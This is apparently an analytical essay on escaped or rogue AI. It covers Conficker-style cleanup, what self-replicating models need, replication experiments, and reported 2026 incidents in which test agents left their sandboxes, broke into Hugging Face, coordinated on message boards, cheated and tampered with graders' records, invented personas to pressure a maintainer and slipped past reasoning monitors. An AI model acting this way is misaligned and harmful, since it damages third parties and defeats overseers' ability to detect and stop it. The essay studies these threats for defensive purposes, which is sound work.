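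This seems too pessimistic about widely used software. Thousands of companies that depend on PHP could share the cost of searching it, and each flaw needs fixing only once. It also matters whether two searches by the same model find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and one thorough search finds 90 of them, which the defenders then fix. If the model always misses the same ten, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. If its misses are random, the attacker finds about nine of the remaining ten, and needs only one. But then a second search by the defenders would have cut the ten to about one, and a third would probably have left none.

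When attackers and defenders have equally capable models, the side that searches for flaws first has an advantage, and for most software that can be the defenders. They lose it where nobody installs the fixes, or where a program is so obscure that nobody pays for the search. Attackers can choose their targets and will tend to go after those systems. Equally capable models might therefore make the best-maintained systems safer than they are today and the worst-maintained ones considerably more dangerous. Large organisations usually have some of both.

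This changes if attackers have a better model, because a weaker model may never find what a stronger one can, however many searches it runs. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on 226 challenges that used real systems, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Even if defenders had used the older model to fix everything it could solve, the newer one could still have solved at least 52 others. These challenges are not the same as flaws in products, so the numbers apply to products only roughly. But the Zero Energy results also favor the newer model, since GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every attempt it finished.

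The companies that build the strongest models can now give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this depends on the developer controlling the model. A rogue AI might be the strongest model in existence, and the defenders' next best tool might be an older related model or another copy of the same one. A copy would be as capable as the rogue AI, but the defenders would have to consider whether it was reporting every flaw it found in their code.

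## Outlasting a clean-up: the Conficker worm and an escaped model

Installing a fix keeps new intruders out of a machine but doesn't remove any that are already inside. Somebody has to do that one machine at a time. Some of the best measurements of how long this takes come from Conficker, a worm that began spreading among Windows computers in November 2008. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anybody's help. Conficker infected millions of machines, and researchers tracked their number for almost six years.

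### Cutting the worm off

Four weeks before Conficker appeared, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm used. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history written for the US Department of Homeland Security, one security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. A second version of the worm could also spread on USB sticks, which is how it got into some US government computers. Most estimates of total infections were above five million, and the highest was 15 million.

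Conficker did little on its own except spread. Every day, each infected computer checked for instructions at 250 web addresses generated by a formula. The worm's author or authors needed to register only one of those addresses to reach the infected machines. Researchers soon worked out the formula, but they had to block all 250 addresses every day.

Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that run the internet's naming system did this together, in what became the Conficker Working Group. The group had no official sponsor and relied heavily on volunteers. In early 2009 the worm's author released a new version in response, which generated 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. The group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation with over 100 countries. The containment effort lasted nearly a year, according to ICANN (2010), the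 body that coordinates internet names.

The longer list made much more work for the defenders, but it also made each mistake less harmful. With the old list, the author could reach all the computers through a single address that the defenders missed. A computer with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses each day, so one missed address would let the author reach about 1% of those computers that day. Reaching half of them would have taken about 69 missed addresses.

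More seriously, machines with the new version could also pass updates directly to one another, so there was no address to block. Some members of the group thought the long list was mainly meant to keep them busy.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) mentions two small errors by the group in March 2009 that let the worm's author back into part of the network. Nearly a million computers moved to the new version. In April many of them began showing their owners offers of fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people eventually bought it. In 2011, police in several countries arrested members of the gang behind the sales.

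As far as anyone knows, Conficker never did anything worse than this, although researchers had feared attacks on whole countries' networks. Nearly everyone The Rendon Group interviewed thought the Conficker Working Group had succeeded in keeping the worm's author from controlling it. That may give the working group somewhat too much credit, because some researchers suspected that publicity had frightened the author off, and a few suspected that the author had never meant to use the worm at all.

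The group therefore contained most of the harm but did not stop the spread, which continued until about the end of 2010, when Conficker seems to have run out of vulnerable machines. Infection counts would have made the defenders appear to be losing for almost two years after they had taken away most of the worm's value to its author.

### A million machines left over

Once the group controlled the addresses, it pointed them at servers that recorded every infected computer that contacted them for instructions. Asghari and colleagues studied these records from February 2009 to September 2014. Counting the machines was hard because many internet providers give a customer a new IP address every day, so one computer can look like dozens. The researchers avoided most of this problem by counting the IP addresses seen in an average hour and comparing the trends in 62 countries.

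After the peak, the number of infected machines in the median country fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. The decline was about 23% a year in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, even though the attackers had abandoned them long before. If that number kept falling at the median rate, it would take about 30 years to reach a single machine.

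Conficker was hard to clean up partly because it turned off Windows updates and antivirus programs and blocked websites where people might have found help. But much of the difficulty came from the owners of infected computers. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored every warning about the infection, while others caught the worm again soon after removing it. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so people with infected computers were less likely than others to upgrade.

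Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to help people clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster in those countries. Providers may have decided that a worm without a master was not worth the expense, though this was probably a mistake. When the researchers compared the records with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous network of infected computers, about 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. (The overlap was 6% when they compared the records day by day.)

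These rates come from a clean-up that few people considered urgent, and a government fighting a rogue AI could do much more than send warnings. Finland, where providers and officials had been notifying owners since 2005, kept its infection rates low for years. But a more urgent campaign would still have to reach the people who had ignored every earlier campaign.

### When the controllers come back

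Conficker stayed on infected machines after its author had lost control of most of them, whereas Emotet was removed and later came back. Emotet was a large network of infected computers that criminals used to deliver other malicious software. In January 2021 police in several countries seized the servers that controlled it and used them to send out an update that would remove Emotet from the infected machines on 25 April. This was much closer to eradication than anything the Conficker group achieved. But people who knew how to rebuild the network were still free, and in November 2021 Emotet returned, at first through computers infected with a different program, TrickBot.

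Defenders can also run out of money. Shortly before Conficker appeared, the security firm FireEye and others took over the addresses that a spam network called Srizbi used to find its controllers. This worked for about two weeks, but FireEye could not afford to register new addresses indefinitely, and the controllers got their machines back.

In all of these cases, people did the adapting. Conficker could not write its own next version, so cutting it off from its author limited it to the methods it already had. A capable AI model would not have this weakness, because each running copy could look for a new way to spread when an old one stopped working.

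METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024 and doubted that authorities could shut down every copy of an escaped model. Whether METR is right depends a good deal on what a copy needs to keep running.

### What a large model needs

Conficker was small enough to run unnoticed in the background of almost any Windows computer, but a large AI model is too big to do that. The largest models whose weights anyone can download have about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At half a byte per parameter, a common level of compression, the weights take up about 500 gigabytes.

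To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit into the memory of specialised chips. A typical data-centre chip of recent years has 80 gigabytes, so the weights would barely fit on seven. An eighth leaves room for the text the model is working on, and a standard server holds eight. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as eight American homes use on average. If each chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the server costs about $140,000 a year.

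An escaped model would have to earn or steal the money for a server, or take over somebody else's. Earning it might not be very hard for a capable model, because one server can handle many tasks at once. If the model ran 50 agents, each would need to bring in only $2,800 a year. But it would need a steady income, and every payment would involve a bank, a customer or a computing company that might ask questions. Conficker needed no income, because the owners of the infected computers paid for the electricity.

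Ten thousand copies of an escaped model, each on its own server, would need 80,000 chips and 100 megawatts of power, and would cost about $1.4 billion a year. That is as much electricity as a large data centre uses, and it would be very difficult to hide even if the servers were spread over many buildings. Ten copies would draw 100 kilowatts in total, less than a big supermarket. An AI whose only goal was survival could therefore run just a few copies, but it would have much less computing power for anything else.

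Some models may also be much larger than a trillion parameters. A model with ten trillion would need at least eight of these servers, connected closely enough to work as a single machine. Few places have such equipment idle, and its owners tend to notice when it is in use. Stealing computing power would be easier for a model that could run on machines nobody monitors.

### From single steps to whole copies

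Researchers have for some time been testing whether models could copy themselves. AISI, whose break-in tests GPT-6.2 Astra passed in December 2026, released a set of tests called RepliBench in 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, measured how well models act on their own in three areas, including simplified self-replication. Hyperight reports that two leading models succeeded 60% of the time. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, notes that AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The tests measured whether a model could replicate when told to, which is what matters once a model has escaped and is trying to spread, but they don't show how likely a model is to escape and try.

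In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole process on a small network. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a model had to break into another machine, copy its weights there and start the copy running. One Chinese model with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts. A newer model from the same family, with only 27 billion parameters and running on a single chip, succeeded in 33%, about the same rate as OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

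Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that the world was fast approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* contrasts this with the view of Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in breaking into networks, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. O'Reilly's objection is a good one for companies, but it is weaker for places where nobody monitors anything, such as most homes.

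The newest study, Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), reports experiments at Anthropic with internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication, but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence, though only in simplified tests. These tests left out some security steps, according to the Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026).

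Small models struggle to complete the whole sequence, but this may not last long. Suppose replication takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will complete all 20 only 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. A model can therefore look competent at every step and still usually fail, until a modest improvement makes it succeed regularly. Real models can also notice a mistake and try again, so the improvement they need is even smaller.

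Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the usual rate, and thought they might be able to spread with their own weights soon afterwards. This forecast is an extrapolation, and the simplified tests may have left out the hardest parts. But it only requires small models to learn to do what larger ones already can, which they have done many times before.

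### What gives a copy away

The best argument that an escaped model would not last long is that heavy computing leaves traces. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself at present because of the resources required. Buying chips also leaves records, and an extra server may cause an unexplained rise in an office's electricity bill.

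Smaller models leave smaller traces of all these kinds. The figures below assume half a byte per parameter and an ordinary connection of 100 megabits a second. The power figures are rough.

| Parameters | Size of the weights | Time to copy | Hardware | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 11 hours | Server with eight data-centre chips | About 10 kW |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 18 minutes | One good gaming graphics card | About 0.5 kW |
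| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes | An ordinary laptop, slowly | Under 0.1 kW |

A household might download 13.5 gigabytes to install a video game. Half a kilowatt is less than a microwave oven uses, and the owner of a hijacked machine pays for the electricity. The two smaller models therefore leave almost nothing for a bank, an electricity company or a chip seller to notice. Zhou and Freeman add that a replicator might not have to copy its weights from machine to machine, because it could download them again from a public website. The transfer would look even more ordinary, although the website could remove the file.

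The small models that are easiest to hide are also, so far, much less dangerous than large ones. Nothing in these experiments suggests that television boxes running 9-billion-parameter models could take over a country, or even run a sophisticated fraud. But Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model did better than a model more than four times its size, and if small models keep improving, their limited abilities will provide less and less protection. The danger also depends on how much large models improve, because a small model that would have been alarming in 2024 may be only a nuisance once everyone's defences run on better models.

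*Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that could spread by copying only a few text files. They are built with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools and lets it act for its user. The files contain what makes each agent distinctive, while the model runs on a company's computers elsewhere and does not need to be copied. The essay does not present such agents as a likely threat to humanity's existence, but it predicts that they would be about as hard to get rid of as computer viruses and warns that the ones best at spreading could soon outnumber the rest.

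An agent that relies on a model run by a company has much the same weakness as Conficker. It has to contact somebody else's computers to get anything done, and the company could refuse its requests. If the agent switched to a model on hardware it controlled, the company could no longer cut it off, but the agent would then need its own chips and power.

### Growth against removal

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to take days to double in number. That is slow for a computer worm, but clean-up is much slower. One copy could become a million in 60 days if the number of copies doubled every three days, or in 140 days if it doubled every week. At the median country's rate of removing Conficker, people would remove less than 1% of the copies in a week.

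Like Conficker, an escaped model that copies itself would stop spreading once it ran out of devices it could get into, and each fix would leave it with fewer. But if its copies could work out how to use unfamiliar hardware, it would take longer to reach that limit, and it might find new flaws after people had fixed the old ones.

Defenders can reverse the growth without finding every copy if they remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves. Suppose each copy makes four attempts to spread before defenders remove it, and each attempt works one time in three, as in Palisade's best result with a small model. Each copy then leaves an average of 1.33 new copies behind, so the population grows. An outbreak that starts with one copy still has a 43% chance of dying out by chance, but one that starts with ten has only about a 0.02% chance. If defenders removed each copy after two attempts,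 it would leave an average of 0.67 new copies behind, and the outbreak would die out however many copies it started with.

Halving the number of attempts sounds achievable on a company network, where somebody may notice the first one, but it would be harder on household devices. Asghari and colleagues concluded from Conficker that automatic updates and automatic clean-up were among the strongest tools, because they do not depend on owners' attention. Many cheap television boxes rarely or never receive updates, and few people would think to check one for an intruder while it still worked.

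This may be why Anthropic, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), recommends making devices harder to infect and preparing for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". If the first replicators are small and not very capable, that world might resemble the one Conficker left behind, with infections that last for years on neglected machines and do limited harm. It would be much harder for a large model to persist this way, because it would need a steady supply of expensive chips that somebody else owned or sold.

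## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

In tests of self-replication, researchers tell a model to spread, so the results show what it can do but not what it will do unasked. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a command line. The agents broke into the company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. By early August, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported incidents of their own.

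### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking while it ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well models can find and exploit software flaws. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

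Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible, though nobody had intended that. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. By 8 July some had left their test environment and reached the internet. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold solutions or other material about the test, and on 10 July one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset.

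The agents got into Hugging Face's own servers on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the company's count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, starting on 9 July. The agents took 7,677 of them on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute.

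Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through AI-assisted monitoring, which looks for connections among many minor security signals. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They also tried to use AI to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events, but the leading commercial models refused because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours. It said this work would usually take days. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents had carried it out.

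OpenAI also did not know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into more of its own systems. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored, and OpenAI realised that the agents had been in Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had shut them out a week earlier.

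### Two months of warnings

The behaviour had begun by 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed and left a note on a shared internal service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found and answered such notes, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents were using it to reach the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this.

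On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its security tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating.

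Agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt service started, and they had a new message board later the same day. The rebuild had erased the old messages, but the new agents ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for using improvised ways to communicate, which probably strengthened both habits. Emotet needed its old operators to return, but no individual agent had to survive this clean-up, because new agents from the same model were inclined to do the same thing.

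Material that agents left behind also helped later ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had stored and used them to regain administrator rights. To prevent this, somebody would have had to find what the agents had left in storage as well as end every run.

### Working on after finding the answers

OpenAI let two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July, when about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

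The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how their answers would be checked. They did not need it to get the answers. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, reports that within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check how they had obtained each answer and reject any obtained by cheating. They spent the following days trying to fool this grader. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

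The agents divided this work much as a large organisation would. One with a large computing budget took over the notes of another whose budget was running out, then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Agents also recruited volunteers for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteers' own tasks. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. At least one refused to take part, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, but METR found that such doubts very rarely changed what agents did.

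The effort was also wasteful. Agents announced patterns in their data that others soon disproved, overwrote one another's files, and sometimes crashed their own runs. In the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the grader. METR could not tell how much the coordination had helped or distracted them. The agents were persistent but showed poor judgement, since trying to submit an answer would have been more sensible, even for an agent that meant to cheat.

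### How far to trust the record

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read in the time available, so it gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR did not catch any of them lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

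The attackers had also tampered with the record to deceive an imagined grader. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, and all the false entries that METR found were small, obvious tests.

The outline of events is still fairly secure, because Hugging Face and OpenAI worked from separate records and their accounts are consistent. The agents' motives are less certain. The analysis sampled 100 agents from the hour when the most agents joined the attack, and found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

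OpenAI also set the scope of the review, which excluded the events in May, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise. The newsletter Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much. Much of what outsiders know about such incidents therefore depends on which companies choose to look for and report them.

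### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

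In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public package repository. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before the repository's security system removed it. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

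Anthropic at first considered these cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but later withdrew that judgment. After a fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away good evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When its researchers reran the third incident from different points, the model usually kept attacking, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been lucky. The researchers also found a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four.

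AISI had allowed its agents to use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs of seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

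On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. They ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been acting without permission since 25 July.

| Incident | Earliest attack in 2026 | Discovery | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face |
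| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | AISI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August or later | Anthropic, in a second review |

In these cases, people took much longer to notice the agents than to stop them. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. These organisations may have been less well defended than Hugging Face. But the runs were also much smaller, each with one agent working alone for 10 to 34 hours, so there may have been less activity to notice.

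### Persistence without a wish to survive

MIRI argues that systems able to finish long, difficult tasks will also work around obstacles, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to use the message board the longer they worked, and that harder tasks could have the same effect. None of the four incidents Anthropic examined involved a goal beyond the assigned task.

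There is no good evidence that any of these agents wanted to survive. Some of OpenAI's agents agreed to end their own runs early, or to risk crashing them for good, so that other agents could learn from the result. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining attackers, one mistook the lockout for a busy server and decided to wait until it recovered. Another posted on the message board that a stolen credential no longer worked. OpenAI's account mentions no attempt by the agents to copy their own weights to other computers. Anthropic says none of its models did so in the incidents it first reported, and AISI found no attempt to break out of its test machines.

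This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because few of the agents had to choose between finishing a task and letting somebody stop them. They did take steps to keep their access, and OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts they created. An AI that is indifferent to its own survival also would not necessarily be easier to contain. The threat of being switched off cannot deter an agent that will end its own run to help a group, and the group may carry on without that agent.

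The agents chose Hugging Face as a target without any prompting, which is new and important. But Hugging Face is one of the best-known websites in AI, so they did not have to find anything hidden. Neither did the model that scanned 9,000 addresses, because computers on the internet respond to requests from strangers. None of these incidents resembles searching for a target that is hard to detect, such as a silent submarine or a man who has given up his phone.

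The agents also reached only a handful of companies, and they ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so OpenAI could stop them as soon as it knew what they were doing. This was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. However, after reporting on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, OpenAI found another little-used version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Finding stolen copies on other people's machines would presumably take much longer.

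### A warning, or evidence that defenders cope?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more worried. She calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The agents were far from superintelligent and no person was directing them, yet they controlled parts of a real company's systems within days of getting online. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, failed to take over AISI's hardest test network, but two newer OpenAI models have since solved it. OpenAI expects criminals to start using similar groups of agents on purpose.

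Others could reasonably find the summer's events reassuring. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut out the agents that were still active and rebuilt its machines without knowing whose agents they were. It analysed the attack with a model that anyone can download. One cautious maintainer stopped the worst of the AISI attacks. OpenAI found that the settings it uses in its products can reduce the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold. Its customers are therefore much less likely to see such behaviour than its testers were, though a rogue AI would not keep those settings.

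The reassuring view depends heavily on Hugging Face, whose success may have been partly luck. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment. All 11 agents that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators had stopped by then or soon afterwards. METR does not know why, but suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face did not cut off the remaining agents until the next day, after those coordinators had stopped, so nobody knows how it would have coped with another weekend like the first.

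The attackers also did little to avoid human attention. They mostly aimed their deceptions at an automated grader, and thousands of actions in one day are easy to notice. An intruder trying to keep its access could have worked a hundred times more slowly and still taken about 77 actions on a day like 11 July. AISI described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several of its cases, because it depended on people being alert and not on a technical barrier.

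### OpenAI's new alarm

OpenAI now monitors its tests with software that reads the agents' written reasoning along with their actions. The software is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the teams cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

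According to OpenAI, this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents had been discussing how to cheat for days, often in plain words. An earlier alert would have mattered a lot, because the agents averaged about 320 actions an hour on 11 July and OpenAI took more than a week to act.

But OpenAI had received an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and its staff let the test continue. The more important change is therefore that staff now need a reason to continue a test after an alarm, whereas before they needed a reason to stop it. This rule will be hard to keep up if false alarms are common. If OpenAI launches 30,000 agents and the monitor wrongly flags one in every 1,000, staff will have to disprove 30 false alarms, each within half an hour, and will be under pressure to make the monitor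 less sensitive.

OpenAI also made its claim about an incident it already understood. When Anthropic tested its own monitors on its three main incidents, those that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the worst case. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. Both kinds work only while a model runs on computers its developer controls, so neither would detect a copy on somebody else's server.

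## Plans for stopping an AI that has spread

A developer can end a model's runs on its own computers, but not on other people's. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), who also led RAND's study of extinction, examines what a government could do about copies running elsewhere. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, can keep running without human maintainers, and threatens people on a large scale. He considers only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might take alone and at short notice, and examines three of them, which are nuclear explosions high above the Earth, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools that attack the rogue AI.

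### Electromagnetic pulse

Radiation from a nuclear explosion at high altitude knocks electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field deflects the electrons, which produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over a wide area below. Long wires pick up the most energy, but at the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre conductor would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components attached to it. *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the pulse is strongest when the weapon explodes about 75 kilometres up. No blast and very little radiation would reach the ground.

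This would remove the need to find the AI's computers, but many of them would probably survive. Inside a building with metal walls and no windows, the field would be a tenth as strong, so the same conductor would pick up 50 volts. Concrete and masonry would also weaken the field, though by less, and most modern electronics have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the buildings that house large computing centres may shield them especially well. The damage would also be uneven. According to CSIS, one device could fail while an identical one a few metres away kept working because it faced a slightly different way.

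A single explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed three-quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be some time apart, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover after each one.

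If the targeted tenth of the land held 90% of an AI's 10,000 copies and the pulse destroyed 90% of the machines there, about 1,900 copies would be left. Many of them might have no electricity, since the pulse would probably damage power lines and transformers more reliably than indoor computers, but the people trying to find them might have no electricity either.

Vermeer argues that the plan makes sense only on four assumptions:

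1. The pulse would do enough damage to electronics in real conditions.
2. The United States has enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them.
3. The attack would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers would not respond with their own weapons.

Nobody can settle the first without setting off a pulse. The third is doubtful if the AI has shielded robots or good backups, because it might then recover sooner than a country without a power grid. CSIS quotes a congressional commission's warning that many people might eventually die from a lack of basic necessities after a single pulse. An explosion could also damage up to a fifth of the satellites in low orbit, which people might need if ground networks failed.

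The fourth assumption conflicts with the reason for choosing this option. Launching missiles into other countries' airspace would look like a nuclear first strike unless their governments had agreed to it, and getting that agreement takes time. If governments could agree that quickly, they could also agree on something less destructive. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold for a worldwide attack.

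### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would make it harder for copies of the AI to spread and coordinate, but it would leave the AI's machines intact. Vermeer examines three ways to shut down the internet.

The internet consists of many separate networks, which constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the largest providers all withdrew this information at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those providers are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list of them. Monitoring systems would detect such a large change and might reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also find other routes through smaller networks.

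The system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks like an easier target for the US government. It depends on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations operate through nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all 12 shut down their servers at once, it would take about a day for most lookups to fail, because other computers keep copies of recent answers.

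Blocking domain names worked fairly well against Conficker, which needed them to get its instructions, but a rogue AI could keep a list of IP addresses instead. People rely on domain names much more than software does, so shutting down the domain name system might hinder communication between engineers more than it hinders the AI.

The third way is to disconnect cables and equipment. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 submarine cables in use or planned. But traffic is heavily concentrated. By one estimate, 50% to 70% of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in a single Virginia county. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Cutting off everything quickly enough to help would be impossible, because satellites,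 connections within countries and companies' private cables would remain.

A partial shutdown could do a lot to stop a large model from spreading, but little to stop a small one or to keep existing copies from working together. If it slowed the remaining connections to 1% of their normal speed, copying a 500-gigabyte model over an ordinary connection would take about 46 days instead of 11 hours. A 13.5-gigabyte model would take 30 hours instead of 18 minutes, and short messages between copies would still arrive almost immediately.

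None of these measures removes a copy of the AI from any machine. People would still have to do that, and organise it without the internet.

### Using AI against the rogue

Vermeer discusses two kinds of AI tool. What he calls "digital vermin" would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

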